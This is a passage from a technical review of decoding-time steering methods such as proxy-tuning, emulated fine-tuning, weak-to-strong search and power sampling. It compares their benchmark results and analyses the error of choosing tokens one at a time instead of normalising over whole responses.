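| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (% correct) | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 82% |
| TruthfulQA, open-ended (% truthful and informative) | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% | 105% |

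Liu and colleagues report that proxy-tuning closed 88.1% of the gap on average at 70B and 91.1% at 13B. Calculating from the rounded scores gives 87.3% and 91.8%. Results on individual tasks ranged from 53% to 121%. At 70B, the steered model almost matched the chat model on open-ended instructions and toxicity, but achieved only about half of the chat model's improvement in arithmetic. Proxy-tuning also closed much less of the gap at 70B than at 13B on GSM and multiple-choice TruthfulQA.

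The percentage of the gap closed can be high even when the large model contributes little. The untuned 70B model rarely gives a usable answer to an instruction, so almost any chat model beats it by a wide margin. By the same measure, the 7B chat model alone closes 91% of the gap on AlpacaFarm, 32% on GSM and 52% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. It averages 76% over the five tests, so steering the 70B model adds 11 points to the small model's result.

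On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, which sets the small tuned model at zero, the steered 70B model achieved 70% of the possible improvement on AlpacaFarm, 31% on GSM and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. ToxiGen left no room for improvement. The scale doesn't work for open-ended TruthfulQA because the 70B chat model scored below the 7B one. The "88%" reported for proxy-tuning and the "nearly 70%" reported for emulated fine-tuning are therefore not directly comparable.

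The models in the ensemble also did not all receive the same prompt. The 7B chat model was given its usual instruction markers and, for TruthfulQA, a system message with instructions to be honest and avoid sharing false information. The two base models were given plain text. The ratio therefore includes the effects of both this extra prompting and tuning.

Steering left the large model's most probable next token unchanged at most positions. It changed that token at 13.5% of positions on GSM, 17.3% on AlpacaFarm, 18.0% on open-ended TruthfulQA and 24.6% on ToxiGen. The changes were most frequent near the start of a response, but steering only the first few tokens did not work well, because the base model then tended to repeat itself endlessly. In arithmetic, steering the 13B model raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 to the left of an equals sign, where the calculation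 is set up, and 0.056 to the right, where the result appears.

### More truthful than the directly tuned model

A theory of the gaps also has to explain why the steered model sometimes did better than the directly tuned one. On open-ended TruthfulQA, 92.3% of the steered 70B model's answers were truthful, compared with 85.8% of the 70B chat model's, a difference of about 53 questions. At 13B the figures were 90.5% and 87.3%. The untuned models scored 60.0% and 56.9%.

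A model can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer, so the benchmark also measures informativeness. The steered 70B model was informative in 92.8% of its answers, one percentage point less than the chat model, but it was truthful in 6.5 points more of them. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative was 5.5 points higher for the steered model.

Liu and colleagues suggest that steering may preserve knowledge that direct tuning damages, but the multiple-choice results complicate this. On the same 817 questions, the steered 70B model picked the right option 59.2% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the chat model, even though it was better at avoiding false statements when writing its own answers.

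The directly tuned models are also an odd upper limit on the open-ended test, since their scores fell with size, from 81.3% at 7B to 80.4% at 13B and 79.6% at 70B. A steered model can exceed these scores simply by differing from the directly tuned model in a way the benchmark rewards. Truthfulness also kept rising as the steering strength α increased to 2.0, the highest value tested, while informativeness peaked at α = 0.4.

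### Code models and single tasks

Meta tuned each of the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models in several stages. Liu and colleagues also tried two other kinds of tuning.

For code, the small tuned model was CodeLlama-7B-Python, which is Llama-2 7B trained much further on code. The benchmarks were CodexEval (another name for HumanEval) and DS-1000, a set of data-science problems. A problem counted as solved if at least one of ten sampled programs passed the tests, a more lenient rule than the one used for the emulated fine-tuning results.

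For single tasks, Liu and colleagues tuned models of all three sizes themselves, on the training questions of TriviaQA, a trivia quiz, and separately on those of GSM. The small and large tuned models are more comparable here than in the other experiments because they learned from the same examples.

| Tuning and benchmark | 7B tuned | 70B base | 70B steered | 70B tuned | Gap closed at 70B | Gap closed at 13B |
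|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, CodexEval | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% | 71% |
| Code, DS-1000 | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% | 54% |
| Single task, TriviaQA | 55.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% | 84% |
| Single task, GSM | 40.6 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% | 84% |

The code results are the weakest in the paper. The steered models beat their untuned versions, but in three of four comparisons the small code model scored higher on its own, so adding the large model did not help. The exception was CodexEval with the 70B model, where the steered model led the small one by 1.8 points.

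Single-task tuning transferred well. On TriviaQA, the steered 70B model came within half a point of the directly tuned one. Both tables report GSM results for the same base models, so those results can be compared directly. At 70B, steering closed 53% of the gap when the ratio came from general chat tuning and 76% when it came from training on GSM itself. The steered models also picked up the formatting of the training solutions, and more than 99% of their responses marked the final answer with the data's four hash signs.

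The GPT-3.5 test had no directly tuned model for comparison, so it gives no gap.

### Llama 3.1, one byte at a time

In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine models with different vocabularies by converting each model's next-token predictions into next-byte predictions. They then combine these predictions as in proxy-tuning, except that they multiply and normalise probabilities at every byte instead of every token. They steered the base model Llama 3.1 8B with the instruction-tuned and base versions of OLMo 2 1B, a model from another developer.

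| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B base | OLMo 2 1B tuned | Llama 3.1 8B steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (% wins, adjusted for length) | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (% correct) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| MMLU (% correct) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The steered model did far better than either the base model or the small tuned model on GSM8K (GSM for short) and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. It only matched the small tuned model on AlpacaEval 2, which tests open-ended instructions. As with emulated fine-tuning, the larger base model improved correctness much more than it increased a judge's preference for the responses. Hayase and colleagues don't report results for a directly tuned Llama 3.1, so we can't calculate how much of the gap steering closed.

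### Transferring long reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write long chains of reasoning in which they check their work and go back when a step fails. These chains are a harder test for a token-by-token method than short chat responses, because they can run to thousands of tokens and an early mistake can spoil the rest.

Ouyang and colleagues took the ratio from small Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and applied it to the 32B base model. They compared the result with a 32B model tuned directly with the same kind of training, averaging accuracy over 32 sampled responses per question. How much of the gap this closed depended on the size of the small models.

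| Benchmark | 1.5B pair | 7B pair | 14B pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 40% | 82% | 95% |
| AIME 2024 | 38% | 54% | 62% |
| AMC 2023 | 13% | 35% | 74% |
| Minerva | 33% | 87% | 105% |
| OlympiadBench | 31% | 73% | 88% |
| GSM8K | 8% | 50% | 85% |
| Average | 27% | 63% | 85% |

(The paper prints 84.1% for Minerva with the 1.5B pair, but its own accuracies give 33%.)

Some of the low figures in the first column may be due to a mismatch between the prompt and the one used to train the 1.5B model. But the share of the gap closed also rose from the 7B pair to the 14B pair on every benchmark. On average, the tuned 14B model would close about 64% of the gap by itself, so it again accounts for a large part of the steered model's 85%.

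A 14B base model steered with the 7B pair also outscored the directly tuned 14B model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, by 16.2% to 14.4%. When Ouyang and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of several samples was right, the steered 32B model matched or beat the directly tuned one on all six benchmarks. They suspect that combining several models makes the attempts more varied.

Zhang and colleagues instead used a small model trained on written reasoning. DeepSeek had tuned it on 800,000 examples from its large reasoning model R1. The small models each had 1.5B parameters, and the target was again Qwen2.5-32B. The directly tuned model was DeepSeek's 32B version. Accuracy is averaged over eight samples.

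| Benchmark | 32B base | 32B steered | 32B tuned | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 45.8 | 25% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 35.0 | 41% |
| AMC 2023 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 | 25% |
| MATH, hardest level | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.7 | 38% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 | 26% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 48.3 | 54.1 | 75.4 | 21% |

The average share of the gap closed is about 30%, close to the 27% that Ouyang and colleagues found with a pair of the same size. Replacing the 1.5B reasoning model with a 7B one raised the share to 68% on AIME 2024 and 64% on AMC. With the small pair, the steered model beat both the base model and the small reasoning model on every benchmark, so the large model contributed something in each case.

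Zhang and colleagues also trained the small reasoning model further on pairs of answers, one from it and one from the large model, where only one was correct. This raised the average improvement over the base model only from 21.5% to 24.2%, and the programming score fell.

The settings greatly affected accuracy in this experiment. In the first version of the paper, which reports the same AIME and AMC scores, Zhang and colleagues left the first 100 tokens of each response unsteered because steering from the start could cause repetition. Without this delay, accuracy on AMC dropped from 62.2% to 50.9%, below the untuned model's 57.2%. Accuracy was 36.6% at a strength of 0.5 and 41.9% at 1.5. Ouyang and colleagues' results were much less sensitive, with accuracy on MATH500 highest at a strength of 0.5 and reasonably good from 0.3 to 1.5.

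Zhang and colleagues describe failures of whole responses. In one, the steered model set up a geometry problem correctly but missed the idea that would solve it, and rederived the same conditions for over a thousand tokens before guessing. In another, it worked out that a position in a game was winning, listed it as losing a few lines later, and abandoned the correct pattern it had nearly found.

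## The view that choosing token by token costs quality

A response can fail even when no single token looks like a mistake. In the reasoning experiments, one steered model set up a geometry problem correctly, then repeated itself for over a thousand tokens without making progress. One possible explanation is the normalisation error. The per-token sampler S leaves out the look-ahead factor F, so it picks each token without accounting for what the large model is likely to write next, and it can't revise that token later. If this error causes much of the problem, a method that uses the same models to score longer stretches of text should come closer to the directly tuned model.

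The evidence comes from related methods: generation guided by reward models, search over chunks of text, products of several models, and sharpened versions of one model. None of these experiments measures the difference between S and G for a tuned-to-untuned ratio.

### A different target at every step

Rashid and colleagues studied methods that use a separate reward model in place of the ratio. At each step, the sampler multiplies the base model's probability for a token by the exponentiated reward of the text up to and including that token, then normalises over the vocabulary. Training a reward model only on complete responses leaves its scores for partial responses arbitrary, so they also trained it on partial responses. If people preferred one response to another, they treated the opening tokens of the preferred response as better than the same number of opening tokens from the other,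 at every length.

Even then, the sampler does not reproduce the tuned model that the theory describes. Rashid and colleagues prove that its next-token distribution is proportional to a ratio of two different optimal models, one for texts of i tokens and one for texts of i − 1 tokens. The same algebra describes S. Let G_t be the distribution over texts of exactly t tokens that is proportional to B · w, and let h have t − 1 tokens. Then, as v varies,

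S(v | h) ∝ G_t(hv) / G_{t−1}(h).

S therefore chooses every token as if the response ended with it, whereas G's next-token probabilities all come from one distribution over complete responses. Rashid and colleagues accept this mismatch in exchange for a sampler that runs in linear time. They also doubt that the full-length version is more correct than the others, since the versions differ only in how much text they consider.

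Their experiments include best-of-N sampling with N = 10, which draws 10 complete responses and returns the one with the highest reward. A second reward model provided the final scores.

| Task and base model | Plain sampling | Per-token guidance, complete-response rewards | Per-token guidance, partial-response rewards | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, GPT-2 Large | −0.11 | 1.57 | 2.36 | 2.20 |
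| Dialogue, Llama-2 7B | −1.42 | −0.97 | −0.88 | 0.17 |
| Instructions, Zephyr 7B | −0.18 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.15 |

Choosing among complete responses did much better than choosing token by token on dialogue and instructions, and GPT-4 preferred those responses. On summaries, the improved per-token method was slightly ahead. Per-token guidance did worse partly because of the scores it used. With greedy decoding in both cases, training the reward model on partial responses raised the summarisation score from 1.57 to 2.06, even though the sampler still normalised at every token. A tuned-to-untuned ratio already gives each token a meaningful score, so it does not need this extra training.

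### Ranking chunks with the same ratio

A closer comparison comes from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, who used the same three models as emulated fine-tuning. The large model B writes the text by itself, and the small models only rank what it has written. The search has three settings: the beam width W, the number of successors K and the chunk length L. It works as follows:

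1. Start with W copies of the prompt.
2. Let B write K different continuations of L tokens for each copy.
3. Compute log(T/U) for the whole response so far, for each of the W · K candidates.
4. Keep the W candidates with the highest values and return to step 2, until all of them are complete.
5. Return the complete response with the highest value.

The search reduces to best-of-N sampling with the log-ratio as the reward when W = 1 and chunks are as long as the response, and to ordinary beam search when L = 1 and every token in the vocabulary is a successor. Between these settings, it can drop a bad start early, and it stays fairly close to B because B generated every candidate. It doesn't need a shared vocabulary or access to B's probabilities, so it also works with models that outsiders can only sample from.

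Zhou and colleagues cite a result by Rafailov and colleagues to justify ranking unfinished text. For an optimally tuned model, the log-ratio of a partial response measures how much that text has raised the expected final reward, less the penalty for drifting from the reference model. But that expectation is calculated for responses that the tuned small model finishes, and in this search the large model finishes them.

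In the two-token example, the openings *a* and *b* both have a ratio of 1, although the large model usually reaches the good ending *x* after *a* and rarely after *b*. A search with W = 1, K = 4 and L = 1 scores the openings equally, so it picks one at random and ends in *x* 67% of the time. With L = 2, it draws the same number of tokens but compares complete responses, and it ends in *x* 94% of the time. A wider beam can also help, because it may keep both openings until later ratios separate them.

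In the first experiments, Zhou and colleagues tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and, separately, to summarise Reddit posts. They trained it first on example texts and then on preferences between pairs of texts. U was the model after the first stage, so the ratio captured only the effect of the second. The tuned model and U together guided GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. The reward model that had generated the preferences also scored the results.

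The search used W = 4, K = 4 and L = 5 throughout. Emulated fine-tuning used the best of five strengths between 0.25 and 4, but it could run only on the two larger GPT-2 models, which share the small models' vocabulary. On summarisation, the search did much better than emulated fine-tuning and nearly matched direct tuning. On sentiment, emulated fine-tuning at a strength of 4 did better than the search.

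Zhou and colleagues suggest that changes to single tokens are enough for sentiment, where replacing "hate" with "love" achieves much of the change, but that a summary needs changes across longer stretches. Their tests of different settings fit this explanation. With 16 candidates per step, sentiment did best with one beam and 16 successors, while summarisation did best with eight beams and two successors each. Short chunks worked best for sentiment and medium ones for summaries. Summarisation therefore benefited from delaying the choice between openings, as expected if the look-ahead factor matters more for that task.

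The second set of experiments used AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for length. Each small pair consisted of a public 7B chat model, either Zephyr or Tulu 2, and its version from before preference tuning. The large models could already follow instructions, so the aim was to improve them further. Best-of-N used 16 samples for the 7B model and 4 for the 70B model, and the search used the same number of candidates per step.

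| Large model and small pair | Unsteered | Emulated fine-tuning, best strength | Best-of-N | Weak-to-strong search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B chat, Zephyr | 10.08 | 9.05 | 13.11 | 13.65 |
| Llama-2 7B chat, Tulu 2 | 10.08 | 10.07 | 11.60 | 13.16 |
| Llama-2 70B chat, Zephyr | 16.18 | 15.54 | 17.57 | 19.10 |
| Llama-2 70B chat, Tulu 2 | 16.18 | 16.58 | 16.73 | 19.04 |

Emulated fine-tuning barely changed the win rate, while both methods that rank longer texts raised it. In the last row, however, best-of-N was only 0.15 points ahead of emulated fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues also scored the answers with two reward models. But for Tulu 2, both reward models gave emulated fine-tuning higher scores than best-of-N at either size, and higher scores than the search at 70B.

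With the Zephyr pair, the search also raised Llama-3 70B Instruct from 34.4% to 37.9% and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct from 16.0% to 20.1%. Emulated fine-tuning could not run on either model. No large model in these experiments had received the same preference tuning as the small ones, so the results do not measure what share of the gain from direct tuning the search achieved.

### Why a win for search proves less than it seems to

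The search keeps the candidates with the highest ratios instead of sampling from G, so it favours high implicit reward more strongly than G does. This alone can make it win a comparison. Suppose B in the two-token example is the same model as U. Then S, G and the small tuned model are all the same distribution, and 90% of their responses end in *x*. Best-of-4 sampling from B ends in *x* 94% of the time, so it beats emulated fine-tuning by almost four points even though the normalisation error is zero.

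Tuning the strength addresses part of this objection. Emulated fine-tuning could then apply the ratio up to four times as strongly, but the search still did better on summarisation with untuned settings. On sentiment, the best strength was 4, the highest tested, so a higher value might have widened emulated fine-tuning's lead.

But at a high strength, S can produce tokens that are unlikely under the large model, because the small models raise their probability so much, while the search can return only text that the large model generated. The search therefore gives some protection against a poor ratio, which is a source of transfer error, as well as against poor normalisation. Either protection could account for part of the search's advantage on summaries.

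### Products of whole strings

A fairer test would fix the target and change only how the sampler normalises, as Chan and colleagues did for products of language models. Their physicist-and-author test with GPT-2 only ranked strings, but they also checked whether the choice of normalisation affects accuracy on ordinary tasks.

They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-4 14B, and combined either one model's predictions for two prompts or two models' predictions for the same prompt. The tasks were database queries, school arithmetic, sorting words, multiple-choice questions and filling in structured data formats, with 100 examples of each. They approximated the whole-string target with sequential Monte Carlo, which draws several responses in parallel and weights them. With only one response, this method is the same as per-token sampling.

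For products, accuracy tended to rise as the number of parallel responses grew from one to about ten, then levelled off. When Phi-4 sorted words, for example, the product of two prompts scored 26.2% with per-token normalisation and 28.5% with ten weighted responses, although the 95% confidence intervals overlapped slightly. In most combinations of model and task, closer approximations of the whole-string product were also more accurate, with the multiple-choice exam MMLU as the main exception.

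A closer approximation helps only if the target is good. When Chan and colleagues also averaged the two sets of probabilities, the closeness of the approximation correlated weakly, and mostly negatively, with accuracy. This makes sense because even perfect sampling from a whole-string average of two models gives exactly the average of their accuracies. By the same reasoning, sampling from G would improve a steered model only to the extent that the borrowed ratio makes G a better target than S.

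One check by Chan and colleagues comes close to isolating the normalisation error. Sequential Monte Carlo normally discards weak partial responses and copies strong ones. When they turned this step off while using a rule that takes the lower of the two probabilities, accuracy changed by less than a point. Without this step, the method draws ten ordinary per-token samples and gives each a weight that corrects for the normalisation at every step. They conclude that most of the improvement came from these weights. Unlike the chunk search, this method does not simply pick the response with the highest score.

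Their products never divide by an untuned model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to steering. With equal weights, the product of predictions P₁ and P₂ is their geometric mean, √(P₁ · P₂), which can also be written as

P₁ · (P₂ / P₁)^½.

This has the form of a steered model with P₁ as both B and U, P₂ as T, and a strength of 0.5. At that strength every local normaliser is at most 1, so each disagreement between the prompts can only lower the product of the normalisers. In up-scaling at a strength of 1, some normalisers are above 1 and others below, so they can offset each other. The second prompt also only rephrases the request for the same answer, while a tuned chat model may differ from its base model in format, tone and content. In all the tasks, a program could mark answers as right or wrong, so the results provide no evidence about helpfulness in open-ended chat.

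### Sharpening one model

The normalisation error also arises with a single model, where there is no transfer error because no ratio is taken from other models. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) compares two ways of making a base model's likely outputs more likely. Power sampling raises the probability of each whole response to a power α, while low-temperature sampling does the same to each next-token probability.

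Only power sampling favours a token for having a few very likely continuations, and the difference can be extreme. Suppose a model opens with *b* three times as often as with *a*. After *a* there is only one possible ending, while after *b* there are twenty equally likely ones. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling opens with *a* about 1% of the time and power sampling 99% of the time. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, a later paper with the same main title, use this construction to prove that the two distributions can be almost completely disjoint for any α above 1. (Felix Zhou is the first author here, and Zhanhui Zhou of the paper on weak-to-strong search.)

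They also looked for such forks in real solutions to mathematics problems. They picked some positions where the model's uncertainty about the next token had just jumped and others where it had not. From each position, they had the model rewrite the rest of the solution 16 times. The number of distinct final answers divided by the number of rewrites was 0.63 after a jump and 0.47 elsewhere. Some tokens therefore influence the answer much more than others, so choosing tokens without considering the continuation should reduce quality.

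Karan and Du approximate power sampling by repeatedly revising a response. Their sampler picks a random position in the text, rewrites everything after it at a low temperature, and accepts or rejects the new version using a rule that favours responses with a higher probability as a whole. On MATH500, this took almost nine times as many tokens as writing one response.

The 7B model Qwen2.5-Math answered 49.6% of MATH500 problems correctly with plain sampling, 69.0% at a low temperature and 74.8% with power sampling. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the same model scored 78.5%. Power sampling beat low temperature for all three models on all three reasoning benchmarks, by 1.5 to 14.7 percentage points. But in eight of those nine comparisons, low temperature alone provided 62% to 77% of power sampling's gain over plain sampling. On AlpacaEval 2.0, power sampling was ahead for the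 two Qwen models and slightly behind for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini.

Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu repeated the comparison with five models and averaged over at least eight runs. They added two other power samplers and their own version of Karan and Du's method, which starts its revisions at positions where uncertainty has risen sharply. The table averages their scores over the five models.

| Sampler | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2026 |
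|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 48.6 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 2.8 |
| Low temperature | 63.9 | 64.3 | 33.0 | 5.4 |
| Power: random revision (Karan and Du) | 67.6 | 67.0 | 32.9 | 7.6 |
| Power: sequential Monte Carlo | 69.2 | 65.7 | 32.4 | 7.9 |
| Power: estimated look-ahead (Ji and colleagues) | 68.7 | 64.9 | 32.4 | 7.9 |
| Power: revision at jumps (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu) | 69.9 | 68.4 | 34.1 | 8.9 |

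The advantage of power sampling is smaller here. With Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval, Karan and Du's sampler beat low temperature by 2.7 points, compared with 14.7 in their own paper. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, three of the four power samplers did no better than low temperature. Low temperature achieved 86% of the best power sampler's gain over plain sampling on HumanEval, 72% on MATH500 and 42% on AIME 2026. Looking ahead contributed the largest share of the gain on the hardest mathematics, although no sampler got many answers right there.

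Extra computation does not seem to account for the whole difference. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu generated at least as many tokens with low-temperature sampling as with their own sampler, and kept the response with the highest average log-probability. Their sampler still scored higher in five of six comparisons. The effect of the choice of temperature remains uncertain, because the main comparisons use the same α for both methods, and equal powers need not sharpen the model equally. An even lower temperature would also have made the responses more probable.

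Steering probably loses less quality than sharpening when tokens are chosen one at a time. In sharpening with α = 4, the local normaliser is 1 where the model is certain of the next token and 0.001 where ten tokens are equally likely, so the product of the normalisers can differ greatly between responses. In steering, a tuned-to-untuned ratio leaves many predictions almost unchanged, so the normalisers at those positions stay close to 1. However, sharpening only strengthens preferences the model already has, while a borrowed ratio can counteract them, as it does after the opening *b* in the two-token example.

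## The view that the per-token approximation is good enough

Leaving the look-ahead factor F out of the per-token sampler S may make little difference if the tuned-to-untuned ratio already accurately reflects what comes later in the response. A tuned model raises a token's probability partly because good responses tend to follow that token.

### What the log-ratio contains

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues make this argument exact by treating each token as a separate decision. Suppose that every token v earns a reward r(v | h), and that T is the best possible model for the total reward minus the penalty for drifting from U, with β = 1. The value of a text h is then

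V_U(h) = log Σ U(c | h) · exp(r(c | h)), summed over every continuation c,

where r(c | h) is the total reward of the continuation. The value is high when U tends to continue h with well-rewarded text, and zero once the response is complete. The log-ratio for a token is

log w(v | h) = r(v | h) + V_U(hv) − V_U(h).

It is the token's reward plus the change in value it causes. This sum is called the optimal advantage in reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that every language model is optimal for some per-token reward, so this interpretation applies regardless of T's training method.

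"From r to Q*" gives an example with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model tuned on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The paper takes a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changes the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The log-ratios changed at the altered words and stayed similar elsewhere, although training had only compared complete summaries. This result is qualitative and based on a few examples, and the paper calls for a larger study.

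Rafailov and colleagues apply the same reading to emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning, where the ratio multiplies the probabilities of another base model. Here the argument weakens, for the same reason as in the chunk search: the values inside the ratio describe how U would continue the text, not how B would. Adding up the log-ratios over a continuation c makes the intermediate values cancel, which leaves w(c | hv) = exp(r(c | hv) − V_U(hv)). Putting this into the definition of the look-ahead factor gives

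log F(hv) = V_B(hv) − V_U(hv),

where V_B is the same value calculated with B's continuations. What S leaves out is therefore not the whole future, but the difference between two models' forecasts of it. If B and U are the same model, the difference is zero and S is exact at a strength of 1. With any other base model, S is exact at a given step only if the difference is the same for every candidate token.

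In the two-token example, V_U is 0 after both openings, while V_B is 0.49 after *a* and −1.02 after *b*, so the small model's forecast does not help.

### The same total reward, split differently

Because G depends only on the total for a whole response, we can move reward between tokens without changing it. Take any function Φ of the text so far that is zero for complete responses, and replace each token's reward with

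r′(v | h) = r(v | h) + Φ(hv) − Φ(h).

Over a whole response, every Φ cancels except the one for the bare prompt, which is the same for all responses. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by these Φ terms, because both lead to the same optimal model and the same preferences between responses.

Different placements of the reward are not equivalent for S, because moving the reward multiplies each candidate token's weight by exp(Φ(hv)) and S has no later step that undoes this. With the raw rewards, Φ is zero and S doesn't account for future rewards. A small tuned model supplies Φ = V_U, but setting Φ = V_B is what makes S equal G.

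A variant of the two-token example shows the effect. B is unchanged, and the reward still multiplies the weight of *x* by 1.8 and that of *y* by 0.2. But U now shares B's tendency in a milder form, reaching *x* 70% of the time after *a* and 30% after *b*. Tuning U on this reward gives ratios of 1.32 for *a* and 0.68 for *b*, and G stays the same.

| How the reward is split | Responses opening with *a* | Responses ending in *x* |
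|---|---|---|
| All on the last token (Φ = 0) | 50% | 74.4% |
| As in the small models' ratio (Φ = V_U) | 66% | 82.2% |
| With exact look-ahead (Φ = V_B) | 82% | 90.0% |

The small model's forecast removes half of the shortfall, so the advantage argument is partly right. S loses little when the small model's continuations lead to the same rewards as the large model's, and more when they don't.

### Changing the strength of one tuned model

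Several groups have used the same per-token step with models of equal size, where they could train the target model and compare. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu and colleagues sample from

softmax( α · t + (1 − α) · u ),

where t and u are the logits of a tuned model and its own untuned version. (Tianlin Liu is the first author here, and Alisa Liu of the proxy-tuning paper.) This is the proxy-tuning formula with U as the large model. The output should imitate a model trained with the penalty β/α, so Liu and colleagues trained such models and compared the two.

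The first test used T5-small, a small text-to-text model, and a reward that depended only on whether a summary's length was between 40 and 50. The decoded and retrained models had similar rewards and length distributions at each strength. This is a fair test of look-ahead because no single word determines how long a summary will be. Summary quality fell in both kinds of model as the length reward rose, so the decline came from the target distribution and not from sampling token by token.

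The second test used the larger T5-Large and human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, with strengths from 0.5 to 10. Google's PaLM 2 was used to compare summaries of 1,000 posts. The comparisons generally gave similar results for the decoded and retrained models, even at strengths above 1. Results from the decoded models also correctly indicated that a weaker penalty than the original would improve the summaries.

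Liu and colleagues also checked how often each model gave the better of two existing summaries a higher average log-probability per token. The results were less favourable, because the decoded and retrained models scored similarly at low strengths but differed more as the strength increased. The researchers attribute this gap to extrapolation beyond the two original models. It could also arise partly because a retrained model only approximates G.

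At high strengths, the text can break down. With the chat model Zephyr 7B at a strength of 10, words ran together. When PaLM 2 rewrote a list of arguments as prose, a strength of 2 reduced invented content, but a strength of 5 led to copying and stray characters. Neither demonstration includes a retrained model, so we can't tell whether G would have broken down too.

Liu and colleagues decoded Zephyr at various strengths, and the results suggested that a strength of 0.5 would score almost as well as 1 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10. They then trained a model with the corresponding penalty, and it scored 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the original. This shows that decoding gave a useful prediction about which penalty to try. Since both scores come from trained models, they don't measure how well a decoded model matches a retrained one.

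*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested the same formula on newer models at a strength of 2 and compared it with ordinary preference training, which corresponds to a strength of 1. The AlpacaEval 2 results are length-adjusted win rates, the Arena-Hard results are win rates without that adjustment, and the MT-Bench scores are for the first turn of each conversation.

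| Base model | AlpacaEval 2: trained | AlpacaEval 2: decoded | Arena-Hard: trained | Arena-Hard: decoded | MT-Bench: trained | MT-Bench: decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.4 | 4.5 | 15.6 | 9.9 | 7.49 | 7.09 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.4 | 4.5 | 11.6 | 19.8 | 6.98 | 6.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.2 | 36.5 | 45.5 | 58.0 | 8.21 | 8.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2 | 28.6 | 26.2 | 36.3 | 7.66 | 7.74 |

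Doubling the strength improved every score for the two larger models and lowered most scores for the two smaller ones. (The paper prints identical AlpacaEval results for both small models, so one may be a copying error.) Per-token extrapolation can evidently produce a better chat model than ordinary training. But the table includes no model trained at half the penalty, so it does not show how close S came to G.

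The same group also tested long reasoning by training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for 200 steps to copy the per-token mixture of itself and a version that other developers had improved with reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the original model scored 30.0% and the improved version 37.5%. The trained models scored 38.3% at a strength of 0.5, 41.3% at 1.5 and 37.5% at 2, and their responses were more than 7,000 tokens long on average. Accuracy fell to 29.6% at a strength of 10. So normalising at each token did not spoil reasoning over thousands of tokens at moderate strengths, at least when a student model learned the result.

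### Combining several tuned models

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, start from several models tuned from one reference model, each for a different reward. A user chooses weights λ₁, λ₂ and so on that add up to 1. The ideal model for the weighted sum of the rewards multiplies the reference model by each tuned-to-untuned ratio raised to its weight. Because the weights add up to 1, the reference model cancels, leaving a product of the tuned models:

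G(y) ∝ T₁(y)^λ₁ · T₂(y)^λ₂ · …

Shi and colleagues prove that the response with the highest product is also the one to which the reference model assigns the highest probability among responses whose weighted reward reaches a certain threshold. Finding it would require a search over whole responses. They instead choose the token with the highest product of next-token probabilities at each step, and state that this reduces performance only slightly. Their theorem on imperfectly tuned models covers only the whole-response product, and they acknowledge in their conclusion that decoding such a distribution token by token may reduce quality.

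The experiments compare the method with models retrained on the weighted reward:

- **Summaries.** With Llama-2 7B and 11 different weightings of quality and faithfulness, the decoded models generally achieved better combinations of the two rewards than the retrained ones.
- **Assistant dialogue.** Retraining gave better combinations of harmlessness and humour.
- **Safety.** With Alpaca 7B and preferences for better and for safer answers, retraining was slightly ahead.

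In summarization, a per-token method outperformed the retrained model it was meant to approximate. This can happen because retraining also introduces errors, and because greedy decoding tends to pick higher-reward text than sampling does. For the same reasons, a small gap between the decoded and retrained models doesn't guarantee a small gap between S and G.

Shi and colleagues also combined models of different sizes, using a 7B model tuned for code and two 13B chat models. With weights of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.15, the combination solved 45.1% of programming problems, compared with 41.7% for the code model alone. With nearly equal weights it solved only 22.0%, fewer than any of the three models alone. The derivation does not cover this case because the models did not all start from one reference model. Shi and colleagues also had no retrained model to compare the combination with.

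### Why equal sizes make an easier test

Experiments with one reference model are easier to interpret because they don't apply a ratio from models of one size to a model of another. A gap between the decoded and retrained models comes from normalising at each token, imperfect training or the decoding rule. The results suggest that the normalisation error is modest for summaries and short dialogue at strengths near 1.

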